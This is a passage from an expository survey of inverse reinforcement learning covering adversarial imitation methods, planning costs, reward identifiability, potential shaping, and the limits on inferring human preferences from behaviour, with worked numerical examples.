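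In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, one network is the learner's policy and the other is a classifier, D. The classifier receives pairs of states and actions and estimates the probability that each came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The learner then uses log D as its reward and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, so that its behaviour becomes harder to tell from the demonstrator's. The two networks take turns. For a given policy, the best possible classifier is

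D(s, a) = d_E(s, a) / (d_E(s, a) + d_π(s, a))

where d_E and d_π measure how often the demonstrator and the learner take action a in state s.

At the fork, if the learner starts by going left half the time, D(left) = 0.88/(0.88 + 0.50) = 0.64 and D(right) = 0.12/(0.12 + 0.50) = 0.19. The rewards are the logarithms, −0.45 for left and −1.64 for right, so the learner goes left more often. Once it goes left 88% of the time, D is 0.5 for both moves and no longer indicates which is better. Like Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, GAIL learns a policy that matches the demonstrator's but does not recover a usable reward.

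Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published in 2018, changes the classifier so that a reward remains when training ends:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the learner's policy takes action a in state s. When the learner matches the demonstrator and D is 0.5, f must equal log π(a | s). At the fork, f is −0.13 for left and −2.13 for right, a difference of 2, as in the original game.

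This f is still not a reward that would carry over to another environment. It rates a step towards the coin highly, but the step is good only because of where the coin happens to be. AIRL therefore splits f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where s′ is the next state. The idea is for h to learn the value of being in each state, including rewards still to come, and for g to learn the reward for the present state and action. After training, the engineer throws h away and keeps g. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant, in which the researchers disabled two of its legs after training. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while an ant retrained with AIRL's reward learned to crawl.

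Fu and colleagues prove that g recovers the true reward, up to a constant, if the outcome of every action is certain and both the true reward and g depend only on the state. If g can also depend on the action, changes in g and h can cancel out, and the split is no longer unique. Restricting g to states rules out the explanation that the player enjoys turning left, but g could still learn to reward either the coin or the left-hand square as long as the coin stays on that square.

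### The cost of planning

To judge a candidate reward, most of these methods have to work out how someone with that reward would behave, which is a planning problem. They solve it in an inner loop, which runs at every step of the outer loop that searches for a reward. At the fork, the planning is trivial because the game ends after one move. In a longer game, the value of a move depends on every later move, and the algorithm has to recompute those values for thousands of candidate rewards.

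According to Rawat and Rust, one sweep of a standard planning method takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, unless most moves between states are impossible. For the nine-square board with four moves, this product is 4 × 81 = 324. Planning takes many sweeps, and more when the discount factor is close to 1. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. A robot arm with seven joints, each with ten possible positions and ten possible speeds, has 10¹⁴ states.

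The computation takes noticeable time even in small problems. Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, use Ramachandran and Amir's model of the demonstrator unchanged and run 100 planning sweeps each time they evaluate a candidate reward function. Their program took 134 seconds to sort 20 demonstrations on a ten-by-ten grid of coloured objects by whether they came from an expert who liked red or one who liked blue. Splitting the work between eight processors made a shorter run almost five times as fast, but a flaw in how the program combined the results made it much worse at sorting the demonstrations.

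The single-processor program sorted all 20 demonstrations correctly, but the weights it inferred were far from the true ones. The researchers scaled both sets of weights to length 1 and found an average distance of 1.355 between them, while unrelated sets would be about 1.41 apart. The randomly generated grid contained no blue objects, which may partly explain the error. An expert who liked blue and disliked red could only avoid red, and more processing time would not have revealed the liking for blue.

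Researchers have found several ways to reduce the planning. PolicyWalk reuses its previous policy, which is usually still optimal or nearly so after a small change to the reward. Ng and Russell's linear program needs no planning because it takes the demonstrator's policy as given. The economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller used a similar shortcut in 1993 for people whose choices look partly random. If 70% of the recorded drivers who reach a junction turn left, an observer can use that figure instead of calculating what drivers with each candidate reward would do there. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the observer then does the most demanding calculation only once, before searching for the weights. The estimates are less accurate at junctions that few drivers reach.

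Another approach is to stop the inner loop early. Guided Cost Learning, which Chelsea Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, improves the policy for only a few steps after each change to the reward, then reweights the sampled behaviour to correct for the unfinished policy. GAIL and AIRL also improve the policy a little at a time. They learn from trial and error instead of a table of transition probabilities, so they can work in environments that nobody has modelled, but the learner must be able to practise in them.

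Some newer methods avoid the problem by searching for action values first. Getting from rewards to action values requires planning, but getting back takes one line of arithmetic:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (average value of the next state)

On the nine-square board, moving up from the centre has an action value of −1.9 and leads to a square with a value of −1, so the reward is −1.9 − 0.9 × (−1) = −1. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses this subtraction to make each step of Bayesian IRL need much less computation than in PolicyWalk. It also extends the sampling to continuous states such as positions and speeds. GLADIUS, a 2025 method by Enoch Kang and colleagues, needs only recorded behaviour. It trains one neural network to estimate the action values and another to estimate the average value of the next state, then subtracts to get the reward.

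The formula for a noisily rational demonstrator has lasted better than the other ideas from the 2000s. Katupilla and Lakshminath's sampler and GLADIUS both use it. A 2026 method by Oğuz and Bray uses the economists' version, and Rawat and Rust report that this method is up to a thousand times faster than earlier ones. Hotz and Miller's shortcut is also still in use. In 2025, Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt combined it with a standard reinforcement-learning technique so that the observer no longer has to estimate the transition probabilities. The recent work that Rawat and Rust survey makes little use of largest-margin methods.

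AIRL is also still in use, with an addition from economics. Peter Lee and colleagues (2026) used it to study readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. Because these readers' rewards depend on their actions, Fu and colleagues' guarantee does not apply. Lee and colleagues instead assume that giving up the story has a reward of 0, and measure all other rewards relative to that.

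The same assumption would fix the reward levels at the fork. If the player could also walk away, and walking away were worth 0, we could infer from how often the player made each choice that the coin is worth 2 and the key 0, rather than 1 and −1. GLADIUS relies on a similar assumption. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong value for the reference action gives wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly. For example, stopping may well be worth less than 0 to a reader left on a cliffhanger.

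## What behaviour can reveal about the goals of a rational agent

The algorithms in the previous section all choose among rewards that fit the observed behaviour, and better data would sometimes settle the choice. Mathematicians have proved how far data can narrow the options, assuming a known environment, unlimited data and a demonstrator whose way of choosing is also known. Even then, the reward is usually only partially identifiable, meaning that perfect data narrow it to a set of possible rewards. Skalse (2025) explains in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that we should expect this because people can do the same thing for several different reasons.

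### Three sources of ambiguity

Amin and Singh separate three kinds of ambiguity. One comes from constant rewards, such as 0 for both the coin and the key at the fork. A player with a constant reward is indifferent and may do anything, so no experiment can rule out such a reward. An algorithm that recognised every indifferent player would also mistake some players with real goals for indifferent ones, because an indifferent player can behave exactly as they do.

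Another ambiguity comes from the choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh regard this difference as superficial, like the difference between dollars and cents. But any added constant must apply everywhere. If the reward on all nine squares rises by 1, a move gives 0 and the exit gives 1, so the player still heads for the exit. If the reward rises by 1 on every square except the exit, the player has no reason to go to the exit.

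In the third and most important kind of ambiguity, two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some environments lead to the same behaviour in the one the observer has seen. Each inequality in Ng and Russell's linear program rules out some possible rewards, but those that remain usually include many different goals. Watching the same agent in another environment rules out more.

In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square called x. Perhaps only x has a reward, or perhaps another square, y, has a smaller one and the agent passes through y whenever this adds no steps. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, and its discount factor is 0.8, then y must be worth at least 0.8⁷ times as much as x, or about 21%.

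### Potential shaping

Rewards can also differ in ways that cancel out over time. In an earlier example, a designer paid the token 0.5 for each step towards the exit, and the best policy was to step back and forth forever. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that designers can avoid such loops by using potential shaping. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is 0 wherever the game ends. The reward for moving from s to the next state s′ then increases by

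γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a path leads from A to B to a goal, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and a discount factor of 0.9. The potential is 5 at B and 0 elsewhere.

| Move | Original reward | Added reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 4.5 |
| B to goal | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −5 | 5 |

The return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the original reward and 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9 with the new one. With the new reward, the player gets 4.5 more at once and 5 less on the next move, and discounting reduces that loss to 4.5.

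The same cancellation happens on every route. The potential of each state along the way is added when the player arrives and subtracted when the player moves on, so the return changes only by −Φ(start). Slides from Brown University give the intuition for games without discounting, where the extra rewards around any loop add up to zero.

This solves the designer's problem on the nine squares. If the potential is −0.5 times the number of steps to the exit, stepping back and forth from the centre forever earns a total of 1, while walking to the exit and collecting its reward of 1 earns 1.9. Without shaping, the returns are 0 and 0.9, so the exit is better by 0.9 with or without it.

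Different reward functions can lead to the same behaviour, which helps a designer but makes it harder for an observer to infer the rewards. Someone watching the player go from A to B to the goal can't tell whether the rewards for the two moves are 0 and 10 or 4.5 and 5, although the first pair describes a player who cares only about the goal and the second a player who also likes reaching B. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping and rescaling are the only changes to the rewards guaranteed to keep the same policies optimal in every environment. In any particular environment, many other changes may also keep them optimal.

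### What mistakes reveal

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains unknown if the demonstrator is noisily rational. They use the maximum causal entropy model, in which the probability of an action is exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ). Here λ is 1/β, and V(s) is the value of the state to a player who chooses in this way. Taking logarithms, and replacing Q(s, a) with the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, gives

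R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

where π(a | s) is the observed probability of the action and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state.

The observer can measure π but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that whatever V the observer assigns to the states, the formula gives a reward that leads to exactly the observed behaviour. If every V is 0, for example, the reward for each move is λ times the logarithm of its probability. This reward describes a player who enjoys each move for its own sake and never plans ahead, yet it fits a careful planner's behaviour perfectly.

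The nine squares have 36 rewards to find, one for each move from each square. The four probabilities for a square must add up to 1, so the player's behaviour supplies three independent numbers per square, or 27 in total. This leaves nine numbers free, the value V of each square. Changing V has the same effect as potential shaping, so potential shaping is the only ambiguity left. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to continuous states and actions, such as the positions and movements of a robot arm.

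A perfect player reveals much less. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the corresponding formula for games of fixed length. With discounting, it becomes

R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − A(s, a)

where A(s, a) is 0 for the moves the demonstrator makes and can be any number from 0 upwards for the others. If a perfect player has one preferred move on each of the nine squares, the observer is left with nine unknown values and 27 unknown penalties. That makes 36 numbers, as many as there were rewards to find. The player's behaviour has only ruled out negative penalties.

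A perfect player's choices show which moves are best but not by how much. A noisy player's mistakes show how much worse the other moves are, because large mistakes are rarer than small ones. The observer has to know λ to work out the size of these differences. Otherwise, the scale of the rewards is unknown as well.

### Patient and impatient players

The nine free numbers remain because a choice reflects both the immediate reward and the rewards expected later. An observer can separate the two by also watching a second player who wants the same things but cares less about the future.

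Suppose a player can stop, which is worth 0, or walk along a path to a chest. The walk has an unknown reward x, and the chest has an unknown reward y one move later. Walking is therefore better than stopping by x + γy. With λ = 1, this difference equals the logarithm of the odds that the player walks. A player with a discount factor of 0.9 who walks 92.4% of the time has odds of about 12.2 to 1, so

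x + 0.9y = 2.5

A chest worth 5 at the end of a tiring walk (x = −2) would explain this, and so would an empty chest at the end of a pleasant one (x = 2.5). Now a less patient player, with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5, walks 62.2% of the time. This gives

x + 0.5y = 0.5

Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 0.4y = 2. The chest is worth 5 and the walk −2.

A change in the environment can also determine x and y. If the path reaches the chest only half the time and otherwise ends with nothing, the patient player walks 56.2% of the time, so x + 0.45y = 0.25. Combined with the patient player's original choices, this again gives x = −2 and y = 5. Two perfect players would have walked every time, and an observer would have learned only that neither x + 0.9y nor x + 0.5y is negative.

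Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. Two players with the same reward give two formulas for R. Subtracting one from the other removes R and leaves equations for the two players' values. For the nine squares, this gives 36 equations in 18 unknowns. If the equations determine either player's values up to a constant, they also determine the reward up to a constant.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. The test finds the rank of the equations, which is how many of them are independent of one another. The rank has to be one less than the number of unknowns, so for the nine squares it has to be 17.

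Observing an agent's behaviour under two discount factors in the same environment isn't always enough to infer its reward function. If every move on a board takes the token from a dark square to a light one or back, a bonus for landing on dark squares would never affect an agent's choices, however patient it is, because every second square is dark on any route. On the nine-square board, the token can break this pattern by pushing against an edge and staying where it is, and two discount factors are enough.

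If the reward depends only on the state, an observer can also identify it from a single player, provided the environment meets the same condition. The nine squares meet it, so a spectator who knew λ and knew that the scoring depended only on the square could recover the scoring up to a constant by watching enough games by a noisily rational player. The spectator could also check whether any such scoring fits the behaviour. But a perfect fit would not prove that the scoring doesn't depend on the moves, since some rewards that do would fit as well.

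A deadline can also replace a second player, because people choose differently as the end of a game approaches. Cao and colleagues prove that observing these changes can identify a reward that stays the same throughout the game, if the observer knows what each final position is worth. On the nine squares, a game of five moves starting in the bottom left corner is long enough.

All of this requires accurate measurements. If the observer of the path thinks the patient player walks 95% of the time instead of 92.4%, the estimated reward for the chest rises from 5 to 6.1. If the other player's discount factor had been 0.85 instead of 0.5, the same mistake would have raised the estimate to 13.9. Two players who are almost equally patient satisfy the theorem, but they are of little practical use because small measurement errors change the estimate so much.

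A similar problem arises when transition probabilities are estimated from data. Small errors can make two identical environments appear different, so they may pass the rank test by accident. Rolland and colleagues provide a stricter test that allows for such errors.

The differences between environments need not be extreme, however. Rolland and colleagues simulated two experts with the same reward and discount factor on a grid of 100 squares. One expert's moves went to a random neighbouring square 40% of the time, and the other's did so 20% of the time. This difference was enough to recover the reward up to a constant.

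### Choosing what to observe

By designing the environments, an observer can make up for the information lost when agents never make mistakes. Amin and Singh describe a procedure for an observer who can decide where every action leads.

The observer first looks for the best and worst states. In each experiment, the observer pairs off the states and lets the agent stay in its current state or switch to the other one in the pair. The agent's choice shows which it prefers, so every experiment halves the number of candidates. In each of the other states, the observer then offers the agent a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best state and the worst. If the agent prefers the gamble, the next experiment lowers the odds of the best state; otherwise, it raises them. The odds at which the agent is indifferent show where the state lies between worst and best.

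This takes few experiments because each one tests many states at once. For 1,024 states, the observer needs about ten experiments to find the best state, ten to find the worst, and seven to place all the others between them to within 1% of the range.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control over a real environment. In a more realistic simulation, the observer could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They applied Ng and Russell's method to 100 different mazes, one at a time, with ten settings of the penalty λ in the linear program. Even with the best combination of maze and λ, the estimated reward for at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5.

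### Things that nobody can influence

Some preferences cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many people the observer watches. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or stock-market movements, that changes over time regardless of what anyone does or what else happens.

An office worker who can't adjust the heating may love warm days or hate them. That preference adds the same amount to the value of everything the worker could do, so it doesn't affect the worker's choices and can't be inferred from them. An observer could ignore it as long as the heating stays out of reach. But if a machine inferred the worker's reward from those choices and then took control of the thermostat, its inferred reward wouldn't include the preference required to set the temperature.

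### When ambiguity matters

Whether an ambiguity is harmful depends on how the observer wants to use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the rewards that cannot be distinguished using a given kind of data with the rewards that are interchangeable for a given use. The ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use.

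Finding the best policy for the same environment is the easiest case. Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the learner can use any reward that fits the behaviour of a noisily rational player. It can therefore avoid the player's mistakes without knowing the true reward.

Comparing starting positions is harder, even if nothing else changes. On the path from A to B to the goal, the original reward makes B worth 10 and A worth 9. The shaped reward makes B worth 5 and leaves A at 9. A machine that has to decide where to place the player would choose B under the original reward and A under the shaped one. The player's moves can't show which starting position is better, because the player never chose where to start.

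A reward that fits the observed behaviour perfectly can still lead to bad behaviour when the effects of actions change. Suppose the potential at B is 8 instead of 5, and the machine stores a reward for each state and action, as in Cao and colleagues' formula. Going right from A then earns 7.2 and going on from B earns 2. The return from A is still 9, and the machine imitates the player correctly. Then someone rebuilds the path so that going right from A leads to a dead end and going up leads to B. The machine calculates a return of 7.2 for going right and only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for going up, so it walks into the dead end.

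Making the reward depend on the destination as well as the action would avoid this mistake. The agent would then receive the 7.2 for arriving at B, and Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem guarantees that this kind of shaping does not change which policies are optimal in any environment with the same discount factor.

But rewards for destinations are also ambiguous. Suppose a step onto a frozen pond has an average reward of 2, and the ice holds half the time. The reward could be 2 either way, or it could be −13 if the ice holds and 17 if it breaks. Both have the same average and lead to the same behaviour. If colder weather makes the ice hold 90% of the time, the average stays at 2 for the first reward but drops to −10 for the second.

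Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes change, for any average reward you choose, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives that average in the new environment. A learning algorithm might never pick a reward as odd as 17 for falling through ice, but the data do not rule it out. The proof requires rewards that can vary with the outcome, so it does not apply to rewards that depend only on states and actions.

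A reward inferred from behaviour can still transfer to a new environment without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues show that two experts' behaviour is enough to find the best policy in a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would reveal nothing new about the reward. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent in one of four directions. The agent's actions don't affect the wind, so the reward can't be fully identified. After they had observed four experts, each under a different wind pattern, further experts added no information, and the recovered reward gave the best policy under a new pattern.

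They also studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the firm's behaviour could still be predicted when productivity became much more variable. Assuming that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities (sales, remaining capital and investment) made the weights exactly identifiable, but this requires knowing the right three quantities in advance.

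Other kinds of data leave different gaps. If people compare pairs of short pieces of behaviour and make the mistakes that the noisily rational formula predicts, their answers in theory determine the reward for every possible move. Answers without mistakes would reveal less, since they would give only the order of the pieces. Skalse and colleagues caution that this result depends on unlimited data and the exact form of the mistakes. They also find that most kinds of data have similar gaps when they come from one environment, which suggests that an observer may gain more from a second environment than from a second kind of data.

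### Keeping every reward that fits

An algorithm can try to describe the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour, instead of picking one. The engineer can then see the ambiguities and decide which ones matter.

This takes a lot of data. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the number of observations needed to recover a suitable reward must grow at least in proportion to n log n, where n is the number of states. Metelli and colleagues give a more detailed minimum for estimating the whole feasible set. They assume a perfect demonstrator and an observer who can try any action in any state and ask what the demonstrator would do there. Up to a constant factor, the number of observations must be at least

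(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the number of moves in the game, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the acceptable error in a reward and δ the acceptable chance of exceeding it. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the minimum, and doubling the length of the game multiplies it by eight. A simple method that tries everything equally often comes close to this minimum, so cleverer sampling could not help much in the hardest cases.

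Metelli and colleagues also found that some common assumptions make the inferred reward sensitive to small measurement errors. Suppose going left leads to a coin 50% of the time and going right leads to it 51% of the time, and both otherwise lead to a key. A perfect player always goes right. If the reward depends only on the object, the coin must be worth at least as much as the key. But an observer who measures the 51% as 49% will conclude that the key is worth at least as much as the coin. If the reward may also depend on the action, this error matters much less, because a tiny bonus for going right would explain the choice. So assuming that the reward depends only on states can help to identify it, but can also turn a small measurement error into a large error in the reward.

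Inference is also harder from recorded data, because some moves may never appear in them. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes methods from 2024 that, instead of estimating the feasible set itself, estimate one set inside it and another that contains it. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to select one fitting reward as the algorithm's target. The paper proves how quickly estimates approach this reward, but the demonstrator's own reward may be a different one that also fits.

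Imperfect demonstrators can also help to narrow the set of possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) adds them to a perfect demonstrator, but this requires more data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't need a perfect one. Instead, someone sets a limit for each demonstrator on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator is within their limit, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

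A new demonstrator is most useful when they make moves that the existing data don't cover. Kim and colleagues scale the rewards so that they add up to 1. If the existing data cover ten moves, and the new demonstrator makes other moves 20% of the time, a limit below 0.2/10 = 0.02 is guaranteed to shrink the set of possible rewards. With enough variety in the demonstrations, the algorithm can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator came close to following it. A constant reward always remains in the set, so the algorithm needs another rule to avoid choosing it.

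The guarantee also requires the stated limits to be correct. If the stated limit on a demonstrator's loss is 0.02 but the true loss is 0.05, the algorithm discards the true reward, and further demonstrations can't recover it.

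## What can be inferred when the agent makes unknown mistakes

Every result in the previous section depends on knowing something about how the demonstrator chooses. People forget things, put off work and misjudge risks, and nobody has a complete description of how their goals lead to their actions. An observer therefore has to infer both the goal and the mistakes from the same actions.

### Planners and rewards

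Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is any process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. The person's policy is then

π = p(R)

They assume that the observer already knows π completely, so more data could not improve its predictions. The observer's task is to split π into p and R.

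Suppose a player of the nine-square game always takes a shortest route to the exit. All five of these pairs produce exactly that behaviour.

| Planner | Reward function | What the player is like |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest return | −1 for each move until the exit | Wants to reach the exit and plans well |
| Chooses the lowest return | +1 for each move until the exit | Wants to avoid the exit and plans as badly as possible |
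| Follows this policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Has no goal |
| Chooses the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move in this policy, 0 for others | Enjoys these moves and never looks ahead |
| Chooses the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move in this policy, 0 for others | Hates these moves and always makes them |

The proof of the general result uses the player with no goal. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore rewards and always return that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

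A machine acting for this person also has no safe choice. Suppose the coin is worth 1 and the key −1, or the other way round. Always fetching the coin loses either nothing or 2, compared with the best choice. Choosing at random with equal probability loses 1 on average in both cases. In general, a policy's loss under R and its loss under −R add up to the gap between the best and worst possible returns, so at least one of the losses is half that gap or more. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half of what the worst policy could lose.

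Watching the person in more environments doesn't help. Swapping the coin and the key can distinguish a player who wants the coin from one who likes going left. But a player who wants to avoid the coin and always makes the worst choice will also follow the coin to its new place, because in every environment the policy that gets the least from −R is the one that gets the most from R. The same proof applies to the other pairs, because an observer can treat several environments as one large environment whose state records which one the player is in.

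A perfectly perverse planner is hypothetical, but milder versions of the problem are common. For example, someone who smokes every day may want to smoke, or may want to quit and keep failing.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists also face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simple ones. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong ask whether the same preference would identify the true planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs its description, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

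The simplest pair that fits the behaviour has a program of some length, n bits. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward gives a program for the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a planner that ignores rewards, and set the reward to 0. If these additions take 200 bits, the explanation "has no goal" needs at most n + 200 bits, so it is nearly as simple as any explanation could be. The explanations in which the player enjoys or hates each move need similar additions. The opposite of the true pair only requires adding two minus signs to the true pair, one for the planner and one for the reward.

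The proof assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which short programs can apply a planner, find a maximum and reverse a sign. An assumption like this is necessary because one could invent a language in which a single 0 stands for the true planner and reward. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

A small difference in length can still matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a pair that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as probable. The theorem doesn't rule out the true pair having this advantage over its opposite, but there is no obvious reason why it should, since a program that searches for the highest value is normally about as long as one that searches for the lowest.

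Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the pairs with no real goal. Human mistakes are full of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Deciding which parts of such behaviour are mistakes requires further information, and people from different cultures decide differently.

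This part of the argument is less secure. If the brain contained something like a reward and a planner, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might contain them too. The true pair would then be about as simple as the others, but simplicity still could not distinguish it from them.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, came to a similar conclusion in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, an essay on the website Arbital. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after making any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this problem "easy" because real observers have far less to work with, but he considers it far from solved.

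Suppose a machine has such a table for a town planner and has to design a city. It can reproduce the planner's design exactly, including a road that floods every winter. To improve on the design, it has to know whether the planner forgot about the floods or accepted them to save money. Better prediction can't settle this, because the machine's predictions are already perfect. It lacks a model of the planner's mistakes, which Christiano calls "the main affair".

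Christiano thinks that simple models of mistakes are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, where people behave more or less rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He leaves open the possibility that inference in narrow tasks could become a building block for something more general.

An observer could try to avoid having to model people's mistakes by giving them more time and information and trusting their later choices. In 1974 research cited by Mindermann and Armstrong, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. An observer who trusts the later answer has to assume that the argument improved these people's judgement rather than just wearing them down.

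### Assumptions supplied from outside

People infer one another's goals all the time, and often agree on what those goals are. Mindermann and Armstrong accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observing behaviour. They call these "normative assumptions" because the assumptions concern what counts as rational. An engineer could build similar assumptions into a machine.

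A weak assumption can rule out many explanations of an agent's behaviour. At the fork, the noisily rational player with β = 1 for whom the coin is worth 2 behaves exactly like a player with β = −1 for whom it is worth −2. Requiring β to be positive excludes the second player, and most researchers do this without comment. But it doesn't help with people's systematic mistakes, such as always underestimating how long a job will take.

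An observer can account for some of those mistakes by considering a short list of possible planners. Owain Evans and colleagues simulated people choosing between vegetarian cafés, noodle shops and doughnut shops. Their observer considered a noisily rational planner, one that gives in to a nearby doughnut shop without expecting to, and one that foresees the temptation and avoids it. Each came with and without full knowledge of which restaurants were open. The observer inferred preferences fairly well, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that this is unsurprising with only six candidates, none of them perverse. Even then, some results took the form "either this person's choices are very noisy or they don't foresee temptation".

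The limits that Kim and colleagues place on their demonstrators' losses are normative assumptions too. Someone who plays fairly well under R plays terribly under −R, so a limit on how badly people play can exclude −R. The researchers tested their method on a board of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the best possible return under the inferred reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. It hardly changed for a maximum-entropy method, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method mainly assigns high reward to what the demonstrators did often.

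Kim and colleagues set every limit at 0.1 in their experiment. They acknowledge that engineers often won't know the right limit, and suggest starting with a loose one and tightening it while checking the results.

### Measuring mistakes when the goal is known

An observer could measure how people go wrong instead of assuming it. If a person plays a game with a known reward, only the planner is unknown, and the observer can learn it from the person's moves. The observer can then use that planner to infer the person's rewards in other tasks. Skalse credits Rohin Shah and colleagues with pioneering, in 2019, the use of machine learning to model human behaviour from data.

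This avoids the theorem by adding information, but someone has to be sure of the known reward. Suppose a researcher pays £2 for the coin and nothing for the key, and a participant keeps taking the key. The participant may be confused or may like keys more than £2. The researcher has to decide which, and can't do so from the participant's moves alone.

The mistakes also have to carry over from one task to another. If irrelevant numbers influence people more when they buy chocolate than when they buy wine, a planner learned from wine purchases will be wrong about chocolate. The method is most promising when the tasks are similar and the rewards in the test are large enough to outweigh anything else the person might care about.

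### Speech, brains and code

Asking people what they want does not solve the problem by itself, because speech is also behaviour, and Christiano's table would already include the person's answer to every possible question. A perverse planner who wanted the key could still say "I want the coin". Speech helps only if the observer assumes that people usually know what they want and tell the truth about it. That is much more plausible than assuming they plan perfectly, although even the order of the questions can change what people say about their values.

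The theorem limits only what can be inferred from an agent's policy, so evidence from inside the agent could reveal more. Two programs can behave identically even though one searches for the move with the highest return and the other looks up each move in a table. Someone who reads the code can tell them apart. A brain scan might similarly reveal a desire that someone never acts on or mentions.

Evidence from inside the agent, such as its code or brain activity, still needs interpretation. Many engineers write programs that minimise a number called the cost, and we conclude that the goal of these programs is a low cost, not that it is a high cost and they keep failing. We are assuming that a program's goal is whatever it reliably achieves, which is an assumption about planners. Brains are harder to interpret than code. Collette and colleagues could tell that activity in one region tracked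 a food's value to another person only because they had designed that person's tastes. Christiano suspects that a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would be something like "reproductive success", which is not what people mean when they talk about their goals.

### Irrationality that helps the observer

A noisy player reveals more than a perfect one, and other kinds of irrationality can also be informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which some kinds made the reward harder to infer and others made it easier. The simulated observer knew which kind of irrationality each demonstrator had and how strong it was.

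The observer did much worse when it assumed that every demonstrator was noisily rational with β = 10. This assumption made a far bigger difference than the kind of irrationality did. In one grid, a short-sighted demonstrator that looked at most four moves ahead went to a nearby reward because a second reward was too far away to notice. An observer that assumed noisy rationality concluded that the distant reward couldn't be worth much more than the near one.

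These findings help an observer who already has an accurate model of a person's mistakes, but they do not answer Armstrong and Mindermann, who assume the observer has no such model.

### Small errors in the model

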